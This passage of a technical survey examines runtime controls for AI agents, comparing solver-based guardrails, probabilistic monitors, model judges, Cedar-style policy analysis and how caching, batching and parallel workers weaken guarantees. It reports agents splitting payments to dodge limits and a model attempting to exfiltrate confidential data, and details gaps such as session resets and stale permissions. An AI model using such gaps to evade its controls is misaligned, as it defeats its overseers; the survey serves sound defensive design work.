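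Reading history also makes slow decisions more common. If one read in a hundred is slow, independently of the others, a task with 20 actions has a 55 percent chance of at least one slow read when each action needs four reads, compared with 18 percent when each needs one. Sending the reads together helps because the control then waits for one reply instead of four.

In commercial agents, some of the delay comes from the software around the control. *TraceLab* (2026) found, in records of real coding sessions, that tool calls in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could take much longer than the tools themselves needed. It recommends faster automatic approval and less overhead in the surrounding software, but it doesn't report how much of the delay comes from approval and how much from overhead.

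The longest waits can come from contention, when many agents need the same state store at once. In Fernandez's Redis test, 10,000 requests from 500 agents took 4.3 seconds. If each agent waited for one answer before sending its next request, the average wait was about 215 milliseconds, or 120 with pipelining. Nearly all of that time was spent queueing, since the database was on the same machine.

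Real agents send the store fewer requests because they spend time waiting for the model. If each agent makes one request every five seconds, 500 agents make only 100 requests a second, far below the 2,300 that Redis handled even without pipelining. It would take about 11,500 agents to reach that limit.

A rule that covers all agents together can cause queues much sooner. Fernandez's protocol counts requests separately for each agent, so agents don't need to update one another's counts. But suppose a shop sets one daily refund limit for all its agents, and each decision locks the shared total for 21 milliseconds. The shop could then approve at most 47 refunds a second, however many gateways it added.

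## Can a solver or model checker run on every action?

The Agent Control Protocol is fast partly because TLC runs before deployment. Some researchers instead run a verification tool on each action, which adds the tool's running time to the decision latency. A simple check, such as comparing an amount with $1,000, takes about the same time for every request, but an SMT solver's time depends on the formula, and one formula can take thousands of times as long as another that looks similar.

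### A payment as a formula

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, describe a control called ePCA (executable Proof-Constrained Action), which runs the SMT solver Z3 before each action. The agent must propose its action as a short structured message, such as a transfer of 350. A fixed translation program, with no language model in it, turns the message into a formula and joins it to two others:

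current state ∧ proposed action ∧ safety rules

If Z3 finds values that make the whole formula true, the action goes ahead. If no such values exist, the action contradicts the rules and the control blocks it.

In the main test, the state consists of three numbers: the total paid out so far (initially 0), the daily limit (500) and the agent's privilege level (1). There are two rules:

- total ≤ limit
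- limit ≠ 500 ⇒ privilege ≥ 10

Suppose an agent wants to move 600 in two parts. It transfers 350, which is within the limit of 500, then tries to transfer another 250. The formula now requires the total to be both 350 + 250 and at most 500, which is impossible. If the agent tries to raise the limit instead, the other rule blocks it because its privilege level is only 1. Z3 also returns the conflicting statements, so a reviewer can see that the two transfers together caused the refusal.

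The state can also record what the agent has seen. In a 12-round test, a language model tried to move confidential data from a company's internal network to the internet. The control let it read the data on the internal network but marked the session as tainted, and a tainted session could not switch to the public network. The model tried several workarounds, then stopped.

Wu and colleagues prove by induction that every state the agent can reach obeys the rules, much as a TLAPS user proves an invariant. The proof assumes that every action is checked (complete mediation), that the agent can't change the rules, and that the formula describes the action accurately.

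The formula also has to fix every value that matters, because the Z3 check passes if at least one set of values satisfies the rules. Suppose a refund is in euros and nobody knows the exchange rate until the payment goes through. Z3 could pick a rate that keeps the total under the limit, and the actual payment could then exceed the limit. It would be safer to have Z3 search for a rate that breaks the rules and allow the refund only if there is none.

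### What the 0.44 milliseconds measures

Wu and colleagues compared ePCA with a simple attribute check, which looks at each request separately, and with a language model acting as judge:

| Control | Average | p95 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute check | 0.001 ms | 0.002 ms | 0.003 ms |
| ePCA | 0.44 ms | 1.72 ms | 2.29 ms |
| Language-model judge | 15.3 s | 28.3 s | 180 s |

The ePCA row counts only Z3's solving time, while the judge's row includes the time to generate a full answer. The 2.29 milliseconds is a 99th percentile, so up to one check in 100 took longer, although Wu and colleagues call it the "absolute worst-case latency".

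The formulas behind these figures are very easy for a solver. Wu and colleagues describe them only as first-order logic, a broad language in which no general method can decide every formula. Their payment examples use a much simpler fragment, quantifier-free linear arithmetic, which allows addition, comparisons and words like "and" and "if", but no statements about "every customer". Z3 can decide any formula in this fragment, given enough time.

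In the payment test, every number is also known before Z3 starts, so it has nothing to search for. It only has to work out that 350 + 250 is more than 500, which an ordinary line of code could do. AgentWall's policy engine averaged 0.198 milliseconds, which is in the same range.

A script generated the benchmark's 90 cases: 30 split payments, 30 attempts to change the rules and 30 legitimate payments. ePCA handled all of them correctly with the five language models that produced valid runs. The attribute check scored 50 percent with four of the five models, and the judge scored between 43 and 100 percent. But the attribute check kept no running total. Ordinary code with a running total and the same two rules should have stopped the same attacks, so the result is better evidence for keeping track of past actions than for using a solver.

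The conflicting statements Z3 returned for a split payment include the earlier transfer, so the formula apparently grows with the agent's history. After 200 payments it would contain 200 transfers, unless the control replaced them with a single total. The benchmark doesn't test histories that long. Wu and colleagues say they wanted to show how the mechanism behaves, not to cover production use. Their timings are good evidence that Z3 is fast on small formulas with known values, but not that solvers are fast in general.

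### When the formula is hard

Solvers can become slow when they have to search. Suppose an agent tries to change who can read a folder, and nobody outside the company is allowed to gain access. The control has to check every possible outsider and every way the company's access rules might combine.

AWS has used solvers to check access policies for years. *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022) describes Zelkova, which checks whether a policy makes a storage bucket public. AWS runs it while the customer waits, but only when someone adds or changes a policy. A check takes between a couple of hundred milliseconds and tens of seconds, and small differences in how a query is written can cause "wildly different run times". Zelkova therefore runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer.

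Updating a solver can also change which queries finish in time. AWS compared an old and a new solver on about 15,000 queries, with a limit of 30 seconds each. It kept both after finding that the new one solved some queries the old one couldn't, but timed out on others the old one could solve. In a runtime control, an action could therefore lose its approval after a solver update even though the policy hadn't changed.

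The newer solver, cvc5, now handles about a billion calls a day, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*. That averages about 11,600 a second, but the volume is a poor guide to how long each caller waits. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* reports that one of Zelkova's checks takes less than three seconds for 99.999 percent of the policies tested. A wait of up to three seconds is fine when someone changes a setting, but it is less acceptable before each of an agent's 200 actions.

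*Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) reports a much worse case, using formulas that make statements about every element of a list. Z3 solved 141 of them in an average of 0.79 seconds, but the average rises to 1,033 seconds when each unsolved formula is counted at the 1,200-second time limit. These figures imply a total of about 1,015 formulas, of which Z3 solved only 14 percent.

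It isn't always obvious which checks will make a solver time out. *More Powerful Constant Value Checking with SMT Solving* (2026) used the same version of Z3 as ePCA to check Java programs. Checks that produced an answer took less than two seconds, but one simple piece of code caused a timeout.

Even rare timeouts matter when an agent takes many actions. Suppose 999 formulas in 1,000 take 0.44 milliseconds and the other times out after 30 seconds. The p99 is still 0.44 milliseconds, but the average is about 30 milliseconds, and a task with 200 actions has an 18 percent chance of at least one 30-second wait.

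VIGIL's solver has more work to do than ePCA's because VIGIL's rules, such as "validate a file before using it", cover the agent's whole history. Because that history is finite, VIGIL can replace "every action" with a list of the actions so far, which keeps the formula decidable. But a rule that compares each action with all the earlier ones covers 19,900 pairs after 200 actions. VIGIL's solver stage takes 0.27 seconds, about 600 times as long as ePCA's average check.

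VIGIL's full process took 4.38 seconds per history, and a language model took up 92.5 percent of that time translating written rules into VIGIL's policy language. A company could translate its rules once and reuse the result. The translation can introduce errors. In one case, it dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, and VIGIL then flagged a harmless change to one event. Overall, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 runs that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 that didn't. A language-model judge that read the same histories caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5.

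A system can also avoid running the solver on each action. *Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's plan beforehand, and its runtime monitor then checks the agent's actual actions directly against the rules. In a test on airline customer service, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because the monitor blocked invalid tool calls before they took up time.

### Estimating the risk of a later violation

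ePCA checks whether the next action breaks a rule. A probabilistic model checker can estimate how likely the agent is to break one later.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that learns these probabilities from recordings of the agent at work. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and ProbGuard counts how often the robot moves from one state to another. In one example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17 percent.

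The same method would work for the refund agent. Suppose that after receiving a request, it checks the order 90 percent of the time and otherwise pays without checking, which the rules forbid. After a check, it finishes properly 95 percent of the time and starts again 5 percent of the time. If p is the probability that it eventually pays without checking, then:

p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × p

So p is about 0.105, and the agent has an 89.5 percent chance of staying safe. A monitor with a 90 percent threshold would intervene, although the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong.

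The result is a probability because the agent doesn't always do the same thing in the same state, and that probability is an estimate. If the 10 percent in this example came from 3 cases out of 30, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 27 percent. Wang and colleagues used 30 recordings per scenario. By their analysis, they would need 185 to 1,016 recordings for their driving tests and 530 to 100,000 for their household tests to be 95 percent confident that the error was below 10 percentage points. They chose 30 to see whether the monitor would be useful without that guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything in the agent's past that affects what it does next.

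Calculating the probability with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, took 430 milliseconds per decision. The learned model doesn't change during operation, so ProbGuard can calculate the answer for every state in advance and look it up. This cut the time to 13 milliseconds with 8 states, 28 with 16, and under 50 with 32. In the driving tests, monitoring took about 101 milliseconds. Five yes-or-no facts give at most 32 states, but ten give up to 1,024. If the lookup time kept growing in proportion to the number of states, it would be well over a second with 1,024.

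In the household tests, Wang and colleagues tried two responses when the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90 percent:

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the agent's prompt | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent prevents most unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. The warning preserves more of that work, but the agent can ignore it. In the driving tests, lowering the threshold from 50 percent to 30 percent reduced the false-alarm rate from 75 percent to zero.

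*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a system that keeps learning while the agent works. Its model, a Markov decision process, separates the agent's choice of tool from the uncertain result of using it. The model checker Storm then calculates figures such as the highest probability of success or the expected number of steps left. The highest probability of success assumes the agent makes the best possible choices, so it may be optimistic. For safety, the highest probability of a violation is more useful because it assumes the worst choices.

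AgentGuard runs Storm periodically in a background thread, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it. But an action can take effect before Storm has assessed it, so AgentGuard can warn of problems without being able to stop every unsafe action. Koohestani doesn't report AgentGuard's overhead, and warns that repeatedly checking the whole model could require a lot of computation for complex agents.

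### Language models as judges

Some rules are hard to write as formulas or states. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) lets developers write them in ordinary English, such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". Each rule applies to a particular tool. After the agent uses that tool, the agent's own language model (GPT-5 in these tests) decides whether the rule describes what just happened. If it does, the agent tries to repair the damage and writes a new rule that blocks similar future plans.

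These checks averaged 6.9 seconds for agents that write code, 8.6 seconds for household robots and 11.7 seconds for agents that operate a web browser. Safe tasks for the robots and the browser agents took about 1.4 times as long with AIR as without it. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35. Because AIR checks an action after it has happened, it can't prevent the first incident of each kind, and an agent can't take back a sensitive file it has posted online.

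Other judges are much faster. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents one that reviews each step before it runs and takes 1.57 seconds. LlamaGuard-3-8B, an existing safety model, took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware. It wrote an average of 3 tokens, enough for "safe" or "unsafe", while SAFETY SENTRY wrote 78, including its reasons.

Agents may make dozens to hundreds of tool calls in one session, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). If an agent takes 200 actions in a row and waits for a check on each one, the delays add up as follows:

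| Check | Time per action | Added to 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| ePCA's solver | 0.44 ms | 0.09 seconds |
| ProbGuard, stored answers for 16 states | 28 ms | 5.6 seconds |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.15 s | 30 seconds |
| VIGIL's solver stage | 0.27 s | 54 seconds |
| ProbGuard, running PRISM each time | 0.43 s | 86 seconds |
| SAFETY SENTRY | 1.57 s | 5 minutes |
| AIR, for code | 6.9 s | 23 minutes |
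| The judge in the ePCA tests | 15.3 s | 51 minutes |

The figures come from different machines and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. AIR would add less than 23 minutes if some actions used tools that no rule covers.

The agent in the SAFETY SENTRY tests took 3.75 seconds per step, or 12.5 minutes for 200 steps. ePCA's solver would add about 0.01 percent to that, while the 15.3-second judge would add 51 minutes, making the task about five times as long. If the control sent only 3.1 percent of actions to the judge, as Agent-Sentry did, the judge would add about a minute and a half. Safety would then depend on choosing the right 3.1 percent, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists formally verifying that choice as an open problem.

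## How much can be proved before deployment?

A rule such as "refunds must be below $1,000" stays the same from one request to the next. A company can run the slow solver only when someone writes or changes the rule, and use ordinary code to apply it to each action. The proof covers only the policy that the solver examined, so a changed policy needs a new proof.

### One rule in two stages

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives a small example. An engineer writes a rule about network ports, the numbers that computers use to tell different kinds of traffic apart:

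port > 1024 or port ≤ 80

The engineer assumes that every request uses either a low port or a high one, so the rule should be true for all of them. Before deployment, the verifier looks for a port that makes the rule false. Such a port has to fail both halves:

port ≤ 1024 and port > 80

The verifier, which uses the solver Z3, returns port 81 as a counterexample. All 944 ports from 81 to 1024 fail, including 443, the standard port for encrypted websites. An engineer who tested only ports 22, 80 and 8080 would have missed these failures. The engineer can now change the rule, or keep it if those ports should be blocked.

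At runtime the request contains the port, so the control doesn't have to search for one. If the port is 443, the control checks whether it is above 1024 or at most 80. Neither is true, so the control blocks the request after two comparisons.

### Cedar

AWS designed Cedar, the language of the $1,000 refund rule, to suit both stages. It also has proofs about the language itself, which gives three kinds of work:

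| Work | When it happens | Example of what it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about Cedar | When AWS designs or changes the language | A rule that forbids an action always wins, in any policy |
| Analysis of a policy | When someone changes the policy | The new version allows nothing that the old one denied |
| Evaluation | On every action | This $500 refund may go ahead |

In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) model the Cedar policy language in Lean and prove properties of the model, including that it never allows an action that no rule permits and always reaches the same verdict for the same request, data and policy. The proofs hold for every policy that can be written in Cedar, so a company doesn't have to repeat them when it changes its rules. The team also tested the deployed code against the Lean model on random inputs.

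One of the proofs helps reduce latency. Cedar can select the rules that might apply to a request and skip the rest, which made decisions 10 to 18 times as fast in the team's tests. The proof guarantees that the verdict is the same as if Cedar had considered every rule. Overall, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA, another authorization language, and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent.

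To analyze a policy, the symbolic compiler translates its rules into a formula for an SMT solver. Suppose a to-do list application lets everyone create lists and view their own, and a separate rule forbids interns from creating lists. Someone merges the two into a single rule that excludes interns. The solver searches for a request that the old and new versions treat differently, and finds an intern's request to view his own lists, which the old version allowed and the new one denies.

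The same comparison would catch the error in John's refund rule. If one version has "less than $500" and the other has "$500 or less", they differ only at exactly $500, and the solver would return that amount.

Cedar's analysis misses no differences and reports no false ones, and the formulas are always decidable. This is possible because the language leaves out general loops and other features that would make the search unlimited. Questions about the team's example policies took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to translate and solve. Running the analysis before each of 200 actions would add about 15 seconds, but running it only when the policy changes would not delay the actions. Evaluating a policy is much faster, at under a millisecond according to *OpenKedge* (2026), which describes an agent prototype that uses Cedar.

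AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how its agent gateway uses the two stages. The analysis runs when a developer writes a policy and again when someone attaches it to a gateway. If the analysis finds an error at that point, AWS refuses to attach the policy. It can detect, for example:

- a refund rule that requires the customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member, and so permits nothing
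- a discount rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which permits everything
- a rule permitting Gold customers refunds under $100, alongside one forbidding them refunds under $500

The solver can find these errors without a description of what the company wanted, but it can't detect that a $10,000 limit should have been $1,000 unless someone supplies the intended limit.

When an agent later calls a tool, the gateway only evaluates the policy. It also hides tools that the policy would always deny, so the model doesn't waste a call on them. AWS says evaluation time grows linearly in common cases but gives no figure in milliseconds.

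According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation, so a refund may go through if the rule meant to forbid it causes an error. This makes it more important to check policies before deployment. Cedar's validator does this by comparing a policy with a description of the application's data. It catches most of these errors, such as a reference to a field that doesn't exist.

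### Google's verifier for CEL

Google released its verifier for policies written in the Common Expression Language (CEL) in August 2026. For example, Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, uses CEL rules to decide which changes to accept. Google released the verifier mainly because AI agents now write and rewrite policies, and an agent can produce a policy that passes every existing test but fails on other inputs.

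Suppose a policy allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent shortens it:

- Original: (production and port = 80) or (production and port = 443)
- Rewritten: production and port = 80 or port = 443

CEL applies "and" before "or", so the rewritten rule allows port 443 everywhere. The two versions give different results in only one case, a request on port 443 outside production, and the verifier returns that case.

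Engineers can also state a requirement as an assumption and a conclusion. In another of Google's examples, the assumption is that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and the conclusion is that the policy must deny it. The verifier finds a request that the policy allows anyway, because an earlier rule lets all privileged software into production.

If a possible violation depends on a function that the verifier can't interpret, the verifier returns "Inconclusive" instead of risking a false alarm. A policy that relies heavily on custom functions may therefore get few definite answers. The verifier also limits how deeply it examines nested data to keep the solver from running forever, and users can change this limit.

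The system that evaluates the CEL policy, not the verifier, enforces it. Google says the verifier catches flaws "in seconds" but does not publish solving times for particular policies or runtime latency.

### Rules about history

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so a Cedar rule can't add up three separate $900 refunds. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns written instructions into Cedar policies, leaves rules about the order of actions to future work.

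*OpenKedge* gets around this by including some history in each request. One of its rules forbids an agent with a low trust score from changing a record that a person has edited in the past hour. A solver could check this rule for every possible editing time, but it couldn't show that the rest of the software had supplied the right time.

AWS's Dogwood, released in August 2026, extends Cedar in a similar way. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood's rules can count earlier events or add up amounts, and that a program computes the result before Cedar makes the decision. Evaluation can therefore take longer as the record of events grows, and Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions about past events. AWS made Dogwood a separate language so that ordinary Cedar policies would remain analyzable.

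The lost analysis matters because these rules are easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total, and it requests three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero when the control checks each request, so all three pass. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the control denies it. A TLA+ model with separate steps for requesting and completing a transfer would expose the flaw in the first rule.

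AWS's *Temporal policies* limits such rules in AgentCore to 25 policies per policy engine, three history conditions per policy and a 24-hour window. Customers can measure evaluation time in their own systems, but AWS publishes no typical figures.

### AWS Greenlight

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which works both before deployment and at runtime. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to find conflicting rules and ways for the agent to reach resources it shouldn't. A team can see which past calls a change would have blocked before accepting it. At runtime, either AgentCore's gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, checks each tool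 call and blocks anything the approved rules don't allow.

An AWS representative told the Czech magazine Computertrends that Greenlight's proof applies only to the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modeled. That is more accurate than the broader claims Amazon has made elsewhere, because a proof about a drafted rule can't show that the language model understood the company's instructions correctly. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) says that Greenlight mathematically proves agents "keep within bounds". AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, went further and said there was "no chance of misinterpretation", as ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reported.

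The launch coverage also leaves it unclear whether the proofs cover rules that depend on an agent's history. *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak*, a Turkish news report from DonanımHaber, says Greenlight uses Dogwood. In August, Cedar's tools couldn't analyze Dogwood's history conditions. But Computertrends says Greenlight searches combinations of tool calls for one that breaks a rule. AWS may have developed a new analysis since August, or the proofs may omit some conditions. The coverage gives no latency figures.

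### One table lookup per action

Some rules about history can be both provable and fast. The usual method is to compile the rule into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state after each event. Take the rule "every refund needs its own approval, and the manager can withdraw an approval before the agent uses it". Two states are enough:

| Current state | Manager approves | Manager withdraws approval | Agent requests refund |
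|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Go to "approved" | Stay | Block |
| Approved | Stay | Go to "no approval" | Allow, go to "no approval" |

The control needs to store only the current state, and it checks each action with one table lookup. Checking the 200th action therefore takes no longer than checking the first, whereas in VIGIL the solver's work grows with the history. The control still has to read and update the state in one indivisible step.

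*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses the same automaton before deployment and at runtime. Many agents follow a workflow graph, in which each node is a step, such as a tool call or human review, and arrows show which steps can follow. Before deployment, Agentproof pairs each node with each state of the automaton and searches for a path to a violation. A 5,000-node graph and a two-state rule give at most 10,000 pairs, few enough to search exhaustively. *Agentproof* reports that verification takes less than a second for graphs up to that size.

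A simpler check tests whether an agent can avoid human review. Agentproof removes all the human review steps from the graph and checks whether the refund tool is still reachable. If it is, Agentproof prints a path that leads to a refund without review.

The researchers built 18 workflows to test the tool. It found structural defects, such as dead ends, in 27 percent and missing human review in 55 percent. Because the researchers built the workflows themselves, these results show that the tool can detect such errors but don't measure how common they are in real agents. The method works best for agents with a restrictive graph. If an agent may call any tool at any time, the graph has an arrow from every tool to every other, and the search immediately finds a path to a refund without approval. The control must then apply the automaton at runtime.

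Automata are poorly suited to rules about amounts. An automaton would need about 500,000 states to track a total of up to $5,000 to the cent, while a single variable could store it. *Sapien* therefore writes its policies as regular expressions, a common notation for patterns that automata can recognize, with added variables for values such as an invoice amount. It allows a call only if the agent's history, including that call, could still be the start of a permitted sequence. Some Sapien conditions use a language model to interpret text, which takes far longer than a table lookup.

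### EHV: an automaton inside the language model

In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes applying the automaton while the language model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. EHV sets the scores of tokens that would break the policy to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. The agent never finishes writing a forbidden action, which saves the time needed to reject it and wait for another proposal. However, EHV needs access to the scores, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

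Sharma's main example is an agent that recommends cancer drug doses for children. The policy can restrict which actions the agent can write, but Sharma acknowledges that a permitted action can still be harmful. EHV would execute such an action and record it as compliant.

EHV's latency of less than 1 millisecond per token check is a design target that Sharma has yet to test on the intended hardware. If every check took a full millisecond, an action 100 tokens long would take an extra 0.1 seconds.

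The TLA+ evidence is limited too. TLC generated 1,738 states and found no violations, but only 324 of the states were distinct, fewer than the 343 in three independent copies of the seven-state refund model. Sharma expects healthcare policies to produce automata with 100 to 10,000 states, so most would not fit in a model of this size. The TLA+ result is some evidence that EHV's design can switch policies safely, but it provides little evidence about whether a hospital's own rules are right.

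Combining rules can also make an automaton very large. Five rules with ten states each could produce 100,000 (10⁵) states in the worst case. For large policies, Sharma suggests running separate automata one after another, which in this example would need only 50 states but five lookups per token.

### When the policy changes

If a policy changes while the model is writing, EHV compiles the new version in the background and switches to it between actions. This avoids a pause, but the action in progress finishes under the old rules. Compiling a policy doesn't prove that it is correct, so EHV could switch to a faulty one.

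Waiting for a proof has a cost as well, because agents keep working under the old policy. Sharma estimates the number of actions affected by multiplying the delay by the rate at which agents act. In one example, 5,000 medical agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, or about 139 a second in total. At that rate, the available verification times would lead to the following:

| Work before the new policy takes effect | Time | Actions under the old policy |
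|---|---|---|
| Average Cedar analysis | 75.1 ms | About 10 |
| Agentproof, up to 5,000 nodes | Under 1 second | Under 139 |
| TLC check of the Agent Control Protocol, with one agent | 47 minutes | About 392,000 |
| Manual review in Sharma's example | 14 days | 168 million |

These methods prove different things, so a company can't choose between them on speed alone. Solver times also vary widely, as AWS found with Zelkova. According to Computertrends, Amazon says writing rules with Greenlight takes minutes or hours, so the proof may not be the slowest step.

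Some changes don't have to wait for a proof. In Cedar, adding a rule that forbids an action can only reduce what the policy allows. If a company has proved that no refund of $1,000 or more can go through, that remains true after it adds the rule. The company can block a dangerous tool immediately and analyze the new policy afterwards to check that legitimate requests still work. A rule that permits something new needs the analysis first.

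Agents that write policies could change them far more often than people do. AWS has a language model translate written instructions into Cedar, and uses the errors the analysis finds to guide corrections. *AutoCedar* (2026) also uses a verifier to guide agents that write Cedar policies. *VeriGuard* (2025) applies the approach to policies written as program code. It generates and verifies the code offline, then checks each of the agent's actions against the finished policy.

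The verifier still needs a requirement to compare the policy with. If the same agent writes both, it can misunderstand the company's instructions in the same way twice, and the proof will succeed. The previous policy is a useful independent reference. In an example from AWS, a store gives discounts on bulk orders, except for limited-edition products. Someone narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the policy look stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount. Cedar's analysis labels the new policy "more permissive". A company could let agents deploy changes that don't get this label and have a person review the rest.

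Rules that depend on an agent's past actions create a further problem, because changing the policy can reset the history they rely on. When someone adds or updates such a rule in AgentCore, AWS ends all the policy engine's open sessions that use one, and each new session starts with an empty history. An agent that has already transferred $4,900 under a $5,000 limit can then transfer another $5,000. This can happen even without a policy change, because the calling software sets the session ID and can start a new session at any time. A daily limit therefore needs a running total stored outside the session.

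## What do caching, batching and trial execution do to a proof?

A runtime control that keeps permissions and running totals in a shared state store has to consult that store before every action, which adds delay. Developers can avoid some of the delay by reusing an earlier answer (caching), checking several actions together (batching), or running an action provisionally while they can still discard its effects (trial execution). All three change the order in which the control reads, decides and acts, so a proof about the old order doesn't cover the new one. The designer can usually still prove a weaker property, but has to decide whether it is good enough.

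### Reusing a permission

Suppose the refund agent takes 10 actions a second and reading its permission takes 4 milliseconds. If the gateway caches each permission for 5 seconds, one read covers 50 actions, so the average delay falls to 0.08 milliseconds per action. As with SAGA's tokens, the delay is uneven, because one action in 50 still waits the full 4 milliseconds.

This relies on the permission staying the same for 5 seconds. If the manager withdraws it just after the gateway reads it, the agent can take up to 50 more actions. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* gives the strict invariant that the gateway now breaks:

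Revoke ≺ TryAdmit ⇒ ¬NewAccept

If the revocation comes before (≺) the attempt to execute an action, the control must not accept the action. With the cache, the designer can prove only that the permission was valid at some moment in the 5 seconds before the control accepted the action.

The weaker property is easier to prove as a number of actions, because steps in the earlier TLA+ model have no duration. Let n be the number of actions that one read covers and "left" the number still available. The variable "late" now counts the refunds that go out after the revocation:

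```
Read    ≜ permission = "granted" ∧ left = 0 ∧ left' = n
          ∧ late' = late ∧ permission' = permission

Execute ≜ left > 0 ∧ left' = left − 1
          ∧ late' = late + (IF permission = "revoked" THEN 1 ELSE 0)
          ∧ permission' = permission
```

The old invariant was that no refund is late. The new one is late ≤ n, and a TLAPS user could prove it with this statement:

(permission = "granted" ⇒ late = 0) ∧ late + left ≤ n

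It holds at the start, when late and left are both zero. A read can happen only while the permission is valid, so late is still zero and the sum late + left becomes n. After the revocation, each refund raises late by one and lowers left by one, so the sum stays the same. With n = 1, this is the two-step design from the TLA+ example, which can issue one late refund.

The proof covers a gateway that discards the permission after 50 uses. A 5-second limit guarantees the same only if the agent keeps to 10 actions a second. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares four ways for an agent to find out about a revocation. In one simulation, the agent takes 100 actions per tick, the unit of simulated time:

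| How the agent finds out | Maximum number of late actions | Late actions in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The authority sends it a message | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| It checks at regular intervals | Speed × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Its permission expires | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| It has to renew after 50 uses | 50 | 50 |

The results match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent acts at a constant rate. They confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real networks. Renewing after 50 uses adds a round trip to 2 percent of actions, and renewing after 10 uses adds a round trip to 10 percent.

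The ranking can change. In another of Parakhin's simulations, a monitor detected unusual behavior and revoked the permission automatically. About 11 late actions then got through with regular checks, compared with 108 with messages, because the next check usually came before the message.

For financial operations, Parakhin recommends sending a message. In a simulated bank, that still allowed about 15 late payments on average, so it doesn't satisfy the strict invariant. Limiting the number of late actions also doesn't limit the harm, because an attacker can choose the worst ones. Under the $1,000 rule, 50 late refunds could total almost $50,000. If several gateways each keep their own copy of the permission, each copy allows another 50. Parakhin proves the 50-use limit in a short written argument and leaves a TLA+ specification to future work.

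### Reusing a verdict

A control can also store its verdict on a request and reuse it if the request is repeated. Fatmi allows this only while the policy version and the relevant state are unchanged. The control then skips the policy evaluation, which took a median of 0.94 milliseconds in Fatmi's tests, but it still has to check whether either has changed. Reuse works well for the $1,000 rule, which has no state, but not for a rule that counts refunds, because every refund changes the count.

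Version numbers make such changes easy to detect. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each authorization carries the version number that was current when the agent received it, and the enforcement point rejects any authorization with an old number. The agent can then ask for a new decision. The strict invariant still holds if the enforcement point compares the authorization's number with the latest number, rather than a cached copy, in the same indivisible step as the action.

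However, a version check also rejects actions that are still safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to promote a dataset after reading that it passed validation. An audit note and a failed validation both change the dataset's version, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. A control can distinguish the two by re-reading the validation result at the moment of the write. This adds a read, but a needless rejection usually leads to another model call, which takes far longer.

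### Ten workers and one count

Suppose an agent may issue two refunds a day, and ten workers process its requests in parallel. Each worker reads the day's refund count, approves the request if the count is below two, and then records the refund. If all ten read zero before any records a refund, all ten approve. The pipelining that sped up the Agent Control Protocol's Redis test leaves the same gap between reading and recording.

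TLC would find the error with only two workers. After one refund goes through, both workers read a count of one and approve another, which makes three. The designer can still prove a weaker limit of 11 refunds. Whenever a worker reads a count that lets it approve, the store has recorded at most one refund, and each of the ten workers can have at most one more in progress.

Even that assumes the store adds one to the count for every refund. If each worker instead reads the count, adds one and writes the result back, ten simultaneous refunds raise the count from zero to only one. The next ten requests also pass, so 20 refunds go out.

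A lock for each agent restores the limit of two, because only one worker at a time can read, decide and record. If each turn takes 4 milliseconds, the agent can make at most 250 requests a second, however many workers there are. When ten requests arrive together, the last one gets its verdict after 40 milliseconds, and the average wait is 22 milliseconds.

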